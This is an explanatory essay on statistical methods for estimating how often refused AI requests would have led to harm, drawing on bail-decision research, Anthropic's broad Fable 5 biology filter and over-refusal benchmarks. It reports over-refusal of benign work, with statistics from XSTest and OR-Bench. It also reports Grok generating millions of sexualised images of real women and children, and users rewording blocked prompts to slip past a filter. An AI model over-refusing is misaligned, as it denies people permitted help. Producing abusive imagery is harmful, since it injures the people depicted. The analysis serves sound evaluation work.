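# Estimating How Often Refused AI Requests Would Have Caused Harm

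## What would it mean for a refused request to have caused harm?

Developers build AI models to refuse some requests because an answer can help someone commit fraud, attack a computer network or make a weapon. Here, a refused request is any request that the system declined, blocked or handed to a weaker model. Refusals also turn away many people with ordinary reasons for asking, so a developer deciding how much to refuse would like to know how often the refused requests would have led to harm. This is hard to measure because a refused request produces no answer, so nobody can observe what someone would have done with it.

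Some refusals come from the model itself. During training, the developer rewards the model for turning down certain requests, and the model then writes refusals as it would any other reply. Others come from a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous, whatever the main model would have written. After a block, the user may see only an error notice. The developer can also set up a fallback that sends the blocked request to a less capable model.

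In each case the developer keeps the request, the refusal and perhaps a record of what the same account did next. It has no record of what an answer would have led to, because the model never gave one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through.

### The Fable 5 biology filter

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. When a classifier fired in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead, and the app told the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, developers using the API had their requests blocked and were given a reason, unless they had opted into the fallback to Opus 4.8.

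Anthropic had for some time blocked a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. For Fable 5 it widened the range to most of biology and chemistry, because its models had become better at real scientific work and it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research. In its 7 August post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company wrote that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked".

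The same post sorts biology requests into four bands, from clearly harmful to clearly benign. The second band is dual-use requests, which are useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The third is what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic knew that this margin was very wide at launch. Dianne Penn of Anthropic acknowledged in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that there might be "some benign requests that end up being blocked initially". The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the classifier improved.

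Over the following weeks the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, took comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's own testing, the August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework should now mostly get through, but much of virology, toxicology and molecular design still does not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version, describes a similar arrangement in which flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and life scientists can apply to a verification programme for looser settings.

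The question "How many of the blocked biology requests were really dangerous?" has at least four meanings, and the answers can differ by orders of magnitude.

### Four quantities

1. The share of refused requests that break the developer's rules.
2. The share that somebody sent with harmful intent.
3. Harm if answered: the share that would have led to harm had the system answered them.
4. Harm averted: harm if answered, minus the harm that happens anyway after the refusal.

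The rule-breaking share is the easiest to measure, since a reviewer can compare the text of a request with a rulebook. Developers usually mean something like it when they talk about a classifier's accuracy. Anthropic, for example, defines false positives for Fable 5.1's safeguards as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a virologist who asks a dual-use question for vaccine work is not a false positive, because the classifier is intended to block such questions. Yet Anthropic also points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they hope to prevent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, which could be true even if nearly everyone the biology filter stops is harmless.

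Developers similarly measure over-refusal, which is the declining of requests that are benign under their own rules. Anthropic reports that in pre-release tests with the claude.ai app's settings, Fable 5 declined 0.49% of a set of benign prompts on sensitive subjects. The share of refused prompts that are benign is a different number, which depends on how many benign and non-benign prompts people actually send.

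A toxicologist and a poisoner can send the same request with different intent. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A harmless request can also be blocked because of text the user never typed, since the Fable classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results.

For harm if answered and harm averted it helps to borrow the potential-outcomes notation of statistics. For each request, let Y(1) equal 1 if harm follows when the system answers, and 0 if it does not. Let Y(0) be the same thing when the system refuses. Both exist on paper for every request, but only one of them ever comes to pass. Writing E[ … | refused] for the average over refused requests:

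harm if answered = E[Y(1) | refused]

harm averted = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | refused]

When an AI refuses a request, Y(0) happens and Y(1) never does. The developer may be unable to observe Y(0), because the person has left the conversation and gone elsewhere.

If someone is refused, finds the same instructions in a textbook and does the damage anyway, Y(1) and Y(0) are both 1, and the refusal averted nothing. Anthropic's official reason for the Fable 5 classifiers reflects this, since it concerns uplift to malicious actors, meaning help towards serious harm that they "couldn't have received from other sources". Y(0) can also be larger than Y(1). If a person asks about an alarming symptom, gets no useful reply and stays at home when they should have gone to hospital, the refusal caused the harm, and that request contributes −1 to the average. An average near zero could therefore mean that refusals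 change very little, or that they prevent some harms and cause about as many others.

Fallback complicates Y(0) further because another model answers the blocked request. For Fable 5's biology filter, that model was Opus 4.8 in June and Opus 5 by August. If Opus 5 is more useful to a malicious user than Opus 4.8, the switch reduced the harm averted per blocked request over the summer, regardless of any change in the requests or the filter.

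The notation also treats each request in isolation, but serious misuse takes many requests. Anthropic explains that its weapons evaluations look at whether a model can help someone through long, multi-step tasks, rather than at single prompts and replies. If a project needs answers to 200 requests and the system refuses them all, answering any one of them would have changed nothing, so Y(1) is 0 for each and the average is zero. Yet answering all 200 would have made the project possible. "Had the system answered" therefore has to mean something like "had the system answered requests of this kind as a matter of policy", and for some purposes it makes more sense to count people or projects than requests.

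Y can also be an amount, such as deaths or money lost, rather than a yes-or-no variable. The case for a very broad biology filter depends almost entirely on the amount of harm. Anthropic accepted a high number of false positives because the consequences of misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". A filter might be justified even if only one in ten million refused requests would have caused harm, provided that harm is severe enough, while a rate of one in a hundred might not justify a filter if the harm is trivial.

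### From request to harm

For deliberate misuse, harm if answered is the product of three factors, each taken among refused requests:

P(intent) × P(attempt, given intent and an answer) × P(success, given an attempt and an answer)

The first factor is the fraction of requests made by someone who means harm. The second is the fraction of those people who would attempt it once they had the answer. Many would not, since people ask in anger, or to see what the AI will do, and then lose interest. The third is the fraction of attempts that would succeed.

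For weapons, the third factor is probably small. Anthropic describes the processes it studies as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. In its chemical trials, people working with the model produced plans that looked plausible on paper, but the model could not overcome the untested physics or the difficulty of scaling up. The factor can grow as models improve, however. Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model behind Fable 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups.

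Some invented numbers show how far apart the four quantities can lie. Take a million refused biology requests. Reviewers find that 300,000 of them break the rules. People who mean harm sent 10,000. Given an answer, a tenth of those 10,000 requests would lead to an attempt, which makes 1,000 attempts, and one attempt in a hundred would succeed, which makes 10 harms. After a refusal there are still 800 attempts, now half as likely to work, and 4 succeed. So:

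| Quantity | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Share that break the rules | 30% |
| Share sent with harmful intent | 1% |
| Harm if answered | 10 in a million |
| Harm averted | 6 in a million |

Quoting the 30% as the share of refusals that would have ended in harm would overstate that share by a factor of 30,000. These values are only illustrative. The second and third factors could be far higher for a scam letter, for example, because the AI's answer would complete most of the task.

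Well-meaning users can also cause harm by accident, for example by misreading a dose or following a faulty instruction in a home experiment. These accidents involve no attempt to cause harm, so they add a separate term to the estimate, P(no harmful intent) × P(accident, given no harmful intent and an answer). This term can matter even when accidents are rare, because well-meaning people are the great majority in most settings. In the example they sent 990,000 of the million requests, and an accident rate of two in 100,000 would produce about 20 harms, twice as many as deliberate misuse. Most of those harms would be much smaller than an attack. A good answer can also prevent an accident, so it is an open question whether refusing this group's requests helps or hurts on balance.

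In the cases so far, the harm comes after the system answers, but some outputs are harmful in themselves. When an image model produces an abusive picture of a real person, much of the harm exists as soon as the file does. The questions of attempt and success then reduce to whether the system complied, which the developer can check by looking at the output. Y(0) still matters, since the user may get the picture from another tool, but a reviewer could at least recognise Y(1).

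An attack, by contrast, may come months later, in another country, from someone nobody connects with a conversation. Anthropic deletes almost all traffic from Fable 5 and its sister models after 30 days, so a slow project can easily outlast the record of the request that helped it. Public data are also scarce. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), more than 100 experts concluded that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks. This applies to answered requests as well as refused ones. Almost all the harm the biology filter is meant to prevent is downstream harm of this kind, which the developer is worst placed to see.

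### What the Fable 5 figures count

No published figure for the filter measures the rate of harm or of harmful intent. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers sessions on every subject, so a session with a programmer who never mentions biology counts towards the 95%.

The testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. The score was 93.18%, but it fell to 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures, according to the article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The gap implies that the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from answering more than a third of the questions. All of them came from a tester running a benchmark, so none of the refused requests had harmful intent, and answering them would have caused almost no harm.

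The 85% is the change in how often the classifier fired on biology after the update. It doesn't measure harm or the share of the June blocks that were benign. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, so most of the requests it now lets through are probably benign by the company's rules, though "generally" allows for some that are not. Fallbacks can also outnumber requests. Anthropic notes that a user who switches back to Fable 5 in the same conversation can set off the filter again with the original message, so one question can count as two fallbacks.

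If the update worked as intended, it should have raised the harm rate among refused requests. In the invented example, answering all one million refused requests would have led to 10 successful attacks. If the filter now lets through 850,000 harmless requests, the remaining 150,000 would still lead to all 10 attacks if answered, so the rate rises from 10 per million to about 67 per million. This happens even though the filter prevents no more harm than before and no user has changed their behaviour. The rate depends on how strict the filter is as well as on who is asking, and the developer could lower it at any time by blocking more harmless requests.

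## What can answered requests tell us about refused ones?

A developer can use its records of answered requests to estimate how often they led to harm. If the system refuses requests even partly because they seem dangerous, the refused ones would probably have caused harm more often, but the developer can't tell from the records how much more often.

### Bail and lending

Courts and banks had this problem long before AI developers did. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a judge finds out whether a defendant turns up for trial only if the defendant is released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied such cases in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluations of new AI systems have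 the same problem, because the data come from the decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines 758,027 bail decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. The judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would do so, to find out whether it could choose whom to release better than the judges. They could check its predictions only for defendants the judges had released.

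One fix is to find released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record as a jailed one, and assume that the jailed one would have behaved the same way. This works if the data contain everything relevant that the judge saw. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate how it can fail. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which the data don't record. The tattoos predict crime, and judges never release a young defendant who has one. The researchers would then know outcomes only for young defendants without tattoos, so they would underestimate the risk of the jailed ones.

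Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether an outcome is missing depends on something the analyst can't see that also predicts the outcome. Ignoring this dependence leads to "misleading evaluations", according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because the additional released defendants have no tattoos either.

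The same thing can happen when an analyst compares refused chemistry questions with answered ones, using a table that lists only the topic and length of each. The safety classifier read the whole conversation, including any files. If a file contained a plan to hurt someone, the classifier blocked the request, but the analyst's table shows only another chemistry question. Most of the answered questions came from conversations without such a file, so they are a poor guide to whether answering this one would have caused harm.

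Developers have an advantage over researchers who study courts. Nobody can recover everything a judge noticed, but an automated filter uses only inputs that the developer could store. A developer that keeps all of them can see everything the filter used. Outside researchers can usually see much less, and even the developer loses the advantage once it deletes the conversations.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

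Some limits hold whatever the reason for the refusals. Let r be the share of requests that the system refuses, let p be the harm rate among those it answers, and let q be harm if answered. Had the system answered everything, the overall harm rate would have been

p(1 − r) + qr

The developer knows r, and also p if the harm is visible. It doesn't know q, but a rate can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting in q = 0 and then q = 1 gives

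p(1 − r) ≤ harm rate under answering everything ≤ p(1 − r) + r

The gap between the two ends is always r, however many requests the developer has on record. A developer that refuses one request in a thousand knows the overall rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. For the refused requests alone, though, the bound runs from 0 to 1, so it provides no information. In New York, where r was 26.4% and p was 15.2%, the formula implies that between 11.2% and 37.6% of defendants would have missed court if judges had released everyone.

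Suppose an image-editing tool receives a million requests and refuses 100,000 of them. Of the 900,000 images it makes, 27,000 are abusive pictures of real people, so p is 3%. With no further assumptions, the rate of abusive pictures if the tool answered everything would be between 2.7% and 12.7%. A mild assumption is that refused requests are, on average, at least as likely as answered ones to produce abusive pictures. This raises the lower bound for the refused requests from 0 to 3%.

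Sorting the requests by type helps more. Suppose the tool answered 50,000 requests to edit photos of real people, and 40% of the results were abusive. The other 850,000 answers included 7,000 abusive images, or 0.8%. Among the refused requests, 80,000 were edits of real people and 20,000 were something else. If refused requests of each type would have produced abusive images at the same rate as answered ones, they would have produced about 32,000 in total. That is a rate of 32%, more than ten times the 3% rate among all answered requests. A developer who finds that assumption too strong could instead assume that the rate for refused requests is between one and two times the rate for answered requests of the same type.

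| Assumption about the refused requests | Harm if answered | Rate under answering everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 2.7–12.7% |
| At least as harmful on average as answered requests | 3–100% | 3.0–12.7% |
| One to two times as harmful as answered requests of the same type | 32–64% | 5.9–9.1% |
| Exactly as harmful as answered requests of the same type | 32% | 5.9% |

The single number in the last row depends on the assumption that outcomes are missing at random within each type. For a more general problem, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly gives a range when the decision-maker may have seen unrecorded information, and a single estimate only under stronger conditions.

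Kleinberg and colleagues also used a multiplier. In their worst case, they assumed that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. Even then, the algorithm achieved 58.3% of the reduction in missed court dates that they had first estimated, without jailing more people. Their conclusion held because most of the gain came from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and those people's outcomes were known. A developer studying refused requests has a harder problem, because the outcomes it wants to estimate are the missing ones.

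### Contraction

Judges differ in how many people they release, and Lakkaraju and colleagues built a method on this that they call contraction. It uses a lenient decision-maker's cases to test a stricter rule. In the New York data it goes like this:

1. Find the judges who release the largest share of defendants. The most lenient fifth released 82.9%.
2. Keep only the defendants those judges released, so that every outcome is known.
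3. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk and jail them on paper, riskiest first, until the release rate falls to that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Count the missed court dates among those still free, and compare the total with the stricter judges' actual results.

The second most lenient fifth of judges released 6.6 percentage points fewer defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of additional defendants to jail, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1%. Contraction only removes people from the released group, so it doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

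The comparison is fair only if lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Kleinberg and colleagues found that, within the same courthouse, month and weekday, defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency. The lenient judges must also be no better than the stricter ones at spotting danger that the data miss, or their skill would be mistaken for the algorithm's. To test this, the researchers trained a model on the defendants the lenient judges released and used it to predict outcomes for those the stricter judges released. The predictions fitted well, so there was no sign that the lenient judges had such an advantage.

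Contraction can't estimate how the 17.1% of defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released. This is a serious limit for AI, since every version of a system refuses the requests that worry people most.

A difference in leniency can still narrow the range. Suppose the invented image company releases a looser version, which answers 950,000 of the same million requests, and the number of abusive images rises from 27,000 to 35,000. The 50,000 extra answers produced 8,000 abusive images, a rate of 16%. Anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 requests that both versions refuse could have produced abusive images, so harm if answered for the 100,000 requests that the stricter version refused lies between 8% and 58%. This range doesn't depend on how closely refused requests resemble answered ones, but it assumes that both versions receive the same mix of requests and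 that the looser version treats the other 900,000 as the stricter one did.

### The counterfactual score

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies systems that may decline to answer, such as an image classifier that makes no prediction when it is unsure. It defines a system's counterfactual score as the average score the system would have earned had it been unable to abstain. If the score measures harm, this is the harm rate if the system answered every request.

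Write x for the input, S for the score an answer would get, and e(x) for the chance that the system answers input x. An evaluator sees S only when the system answers. Choe and colleagues show that the evaluator can recover the average of S over all inputs under two conditions:

- Missing at random: among cases with the same x, whether the system answers is unrelated to S.
- Positivity: every x has at least some small chance of an answer, so e(x) ≥ ε for some ε above zero.

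In their setting, the missing-at-random condition requires almost no extra assumptions. A classifier that has never seen the correct label for a test image can't abstain because of that label. A developer that stores all of its filter's inputs is in a similar position.

With both conditions in place, the evaluator fits one model, m(x), to predict the score from the answered cases, and another to estimate e(x). The estimate of the counterfactual score is then the average, over all cases, of

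m(x) + (A / e(x)) × (S − m(x))

where A is 1 if the system answered and 0 if it abstained. For an abstention, only the prediction m(x) remains. For an answered case, the formula adds the prediction error, scaled up by how rarely the system answers inputs like this one. If it answers one in five, each answer counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar cases without an answer. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because its bias depends on the product of the errors in the two fitted models. A mediocre m(x) does little damage if e(x) is nearly right, and the reverse also holds.

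Choe and colleagues tested the method on simulated data where they knew the truth. They compared two classifiers that abstained 80% of the time near the line where their predictions flip, and 20% of the time elsewhere. The true counterfactual accuracies were 0.86 and 0.74. On answered cases alone, the accuracies were 0.86 and 0.81, because the weaker classifier abstained on many of the cases it would have gotten wrong. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have missed more than half of the gap between the two classifiers.

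The researchers then drew 1,000 samples of 2,000 cases each and computed a 95% confidence interval for the gap from each sample. Such an interval should miss the true gap in 5% of samples. With flexible machine-learning models for m(x) and e(x), the doubly robust interval missed it 5% of the time. Intervals based on m(x) alone missed it in 64% or 91% of samples, depending on the model. Intervals based only on the weights from e(x) were about twice as wide. With simple linear models, however, the doubly robust interval missed the true gap every time, because both fitted models were wrong.

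A further step takes the evaluator from the overall rate to the refused requests. Solving the earlier formula for q gives

q = (overall rate − p(1 − r)) / r

Dividing by r magnifies any error in the overall rate. An error of one percentage point becomes ten points in q if the system refuses 10% of requests. If it refuses only 1%, the error grows to a hundred points, which makes the estimate worthless.

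### Requests the system always refuses

Many safety filters violate the positivity condition by design. If a filter blocks every request above a certain danger score, the chance of an answer, e(x), is zero for those requests, and there are no answered cases from which to estimate m(x). The software will still produce an estimate by extrapolating from lower-scoring requests, but the data cannot confirm or correct it.

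Choe and colleagues did get the right result in a test on real images where two classifiers used fixed cut-offs. They attribute this to the classifiers happening to abstain on similar images and perform about equally well on them.

This takes away much of the developer's advantage over the courts. A complete record of the filter's inputs removes the hidden information, but if those inputs fully determine the decision, identical requests always get the same treatment. Refusals by the model itself are a little different because a model writes its replies partly by random sampling, so it may refuse a borderline request on one attempt and answer it on the next. For the requests it refuses every time, the problem is the same as with a filter.

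*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption when people decide which outcomes get recorded. In New Hampshire, for instance, people facing a murder charge may be ineligible for bail, so there is no record of what they would do if released. The paper proposes that where experts nearly always agree, their prediction should be recorded as if it were the outcome. Applied to an AI filter, this would mean assuming that every request the filter always blocks is harmful. That assumption would be absurd for the Fable 5 biology filter, because Anthropic itself considers many of the blocked requests very likely benign.

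Experts can instead give probabilities. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because of events such as the withdrawal of life support. Three to five experts per patient estimated the chance of recovery had treatment continued. The researchers treat these estimates as informed guesses rather than outcomes. They also found that models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could give very different probabilities for the rest. A model that predicts harm well on answered requests could likewise be badly wrong about refused ones, and testing it on more answered requests would not reveal the error.

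As a remedy, Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators could require vendors to reveal the withheld answer in at least a small share of abstentions. This would be easy for an image classifier. For dangerous requests, it would mean random release, in which the system answers a small random share of the requests it would otherwise refuse.

### AI systems as lenient and strict judges

Without random release, the closest equivalent to the variation among New York's judges is the existing variation among AI systems. The same company runs stricter and looser versions over time, and different companies' systems refuse different requests.

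Anthropic's August update to the Fable 5 filter was a change of this kind, because the model then answered many biology questions that the filter had blocked in June. A comparison of the two periods would also reflect everything else that changed, including who was using the product and why. If the company also upgraded the model, the same request may now get a more useful answer, which would change Y(1). Bail studies don't have this problem, since a released defendant is equally free whichever judge signs the order. The cleanest design would randomly assign accounts to two filter settings on the same model during the same weeks.

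Comparisons between companies are much weaker because users choose where to go. Someone who wants abusive images will look for the company that refuses least, so that company receives a larger share of malicious requests than its rivals. Applying its harm rate to a stricter company's refusals would probably overstate the harm. The records also overlap. A user refused by the strict company may get the image from the lenient one, so the same attempt appears as a refusal in one record and a harm in the other. If the strict company loosened its rules, some of that harm would move to it from the lenient company, and total harm would rise by less than the increase in the strict company's own records.

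Developers can also compare requests just below and just above a single filter's threshold. Suppose the filter scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks those at 0.5 or above. Requests that score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike, but only those at 0.49 get an answer. Their harm rate is therefore a fair estimate of how often requests just above the threshold would have caused harm if answered. If the developer can also see what follows a refusal, the difference in harm between the two groups estimates the harm averted by refusing.

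This estimate holds only near the threshold, and the most concerning requests may score far above it, at 0.99. Users also reword blocked requests and try again, so requests from some of the most determined users end up just below the threshold. Counting only each person's first attempt would reduce the bias from these retries.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photos with Grok. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users asked the chatbot to undress real women and children or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly. X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January and blocked more kinds of edits the following week.

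Because Grok complied, outsiders could count the results. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported a *New York Times* analysis that found more than 4.4 million images from the nine days to 8 January. The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

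The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, showed sexualised adults or children, which scales up to about three million images. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000.

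The sample is large enough to estimate the 65% to within a percentage point. Sampling error matters more for the images of children, because the sample contained only 101 of them. The total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts it at "at least" 23,000, but the sample doesn't rule out a lower number.

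The definition of harm makes a far bigger difference. The Center's definition of a sexualised image included people in underwear or swimwear. The Center did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The researcher Genevieve Oh, whose work TechSpot reported, put the sexualised share at 85%. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) found non-consensual intimate imagery in about 3% of some 50,000 conversations in which Grok generated images. These figures differ in what was counted and in how the samples were drawn. Published values of p therefore range from about 3% to 85%, even for a harm that is visible in the image.

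None of the counts includes requests that Grok refused, so they give p for Grok but not r or q. They are more useful for thinking about stricter tools. If a tool refuses to undress a woman in a photo, answering would almost certainly have produced an abusive image, and Grok's output confirms that people make many such requests when a tool complies.

Grok's numbers don't apply to other tools. Grok had made only 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post, and output then rose about fourteenfold. Much of the demand appeared because the tool complied and its owner was advertising it, so the numbers are not evidence that stricter tools had been refusing millions of such requests.

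Users' movement between systems also means that the sharp fall in public images on X after the restrictions overstates the fall in harm. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Other tools were also available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 24,105 AI-made nude and sexual images on the forum 4chan, found that open-source models with weak safeguards produced most of them. Outsiders may not always be able to count even the public images on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that the problem there goes well beyond Grok and that X blocked his organisation's research into it.

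### When the harm comes later

Grok's harmful images could be counted because the harm was in the output itself. If a company loosens a biology filter, it gets more conversations to read, but it still doesn't learn what people did with the answers. Both p and q are then unknown, so the company can't use either the bounds or contraction.

A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that answering requests is safe, because a developer may not learn of an attack or be able to trace it to a conversation. Suppose a developer answers a million biology requests that it used to refuse, and hears of no attack. If every attack would come to light and be traced to the conversation, the developer could use a standard statistical rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3 per million. If it would learn of only one attack in a hundred, that upper limit rises to about 300 per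 million.

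## Can red-team tests and benchmarks supply a base rate?

Before releasing a model, developers send it thousands of test prompts and count how many it refuses. Some prompts are harmful, such as those from red-team tests, in which people or other AI systems play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. Others are benign, though testers often word them to sound dangerous. The results help developers compare safeguards, but they don't provide the base rate, or the share of all the requests people send that are harmful, because the testers decided how many harmful prompts to include.

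### What the tests measure

The paired design began with *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe questions as contrasts. One pair contrasts killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, with killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model refused almost none of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. A tester who used only one set would have greatly overrated one of these models.

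XSTest includes unsafe questions as contrasts for its safe ones, so their 44% share of the test is not an estimate of how often people ask chatbots unsafe questions.

In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With the claude.ai app's instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful prompts and declined 0.34% of the benign ones. Without them, the figures were 94.67% and 0%. Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, so the figures don't include any blocking by the biology filter.

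OpenAI builds some of its tests from real conversations, but it picks difficult ones that its existing models handled badly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* describes OR-Bench, a larger test on which researchers compared 25 models. The models that rejected more toxic prompts usually rejected more benign ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.878, where 1 is a perfect match. Many of the models seemed safer simply because they refused more prompts of both kinds.

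### From test results to real traffic

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful prompts and 1% of benign ones. A tester runs it on 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. It blocks 475 harmful prompts and 5 benign ones, so 99% of the blocked prompts are harmful.

Now suppose that only 1 real request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter's error rates are unchanged. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 benign requests, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 requests it blocks, 95, or 0.94%, are harmful.

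This is an application of Bayes' theorem. Write π for the base rate, s for the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, and f for the share of benign requests that it blocks. Then

share of blocked requests that are harmful = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

With s at 95% and f at 1%, the result depends heavily on π:

| Base rate of harmful requests | Harmful requests blocked, per million sent | Benign requests blocked, per million sent | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
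|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 | about 10,000 | about 0.01% |

When harmful requests are rare, the share of blocked requests that are harmful depends much more on the false-positive rate f than on the catch rate s. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, raising s to 100% would increase that share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% instead would increase it to 8.7%.

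Even the 0.94% doesn't measure how often answering would cause harm. If it is the share of requests sent with harmful intent, applying the first section's invented rates of attempt and success means that answering would cause harm in about 9 cases in a million.

Test results can also be wrong about f, and a lower f can make refusals look more worthwhile. Testers choose benign prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, while most real requests are about things like spreadsheets or holiday plans. A filter that blocks 1% of tricky benign prompts might block only 0.01% of ordinary benign traffic. At the same base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 49% of the requests it blocked would then be harmful. So a developer that knows only its test scores could be wrong about this share by a factor of fifty, even if it guessed the base rate correctly.

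### Working backwards from the block rate

A developer does know what share of all its traffic the filter blocks. Call this share b. It consists of harmful requests that the filter caught and benign ones that it blocked by mistake:

b = sπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (b − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen's paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that when a screening test is imperfect, the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill.

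In the example, b is 1.0094%. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 0.0094%, and dividing by 0.94 gives 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. But this works only because the example fixes f at exactly 1%. A real developer has to estimate f, and small errors ruin the result:

| False-positive rate the developer assumes | Estimated harmful requests per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 11.6 |
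| 0.99% | 2.1 |
| 1.00% | 1.0 |
| 1.01% | −0.06 |
| 1.10% | −9.6 |

Nearly all the blocked requests are false positives, so the estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers. An error of a hundredth of a percentage point is enough to double the estimate or push it to an impossible value below zero.

More testing improves the estimate very slowly. If the true base rate is 1 per 10,000 and the developer measures f on 10,000 benign prompts, the standard error of the estimated base rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 11 per 10,000. Reducing it to half the true base rate would take around 4.5 million benign prompts, which would also have to be a fair sample of the benign requests that people really send.

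Medicine has the same problem. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues estimate how common HIV was among pregnant participants in an East African health study. Of the 225 who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had compared the rapid test with a more reliable one and found that the rapid test detected 94.1% of infections and gave negative results for 96.9% of uninfected people. Adjusting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

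The 96.9% figure came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom the rapid test wrongly marked as positive. The corrected estimate would have been nearly 6% with no false positives and about −1% with two. HIV was also hundreds of times more common in that study than harmful requests are in the example.

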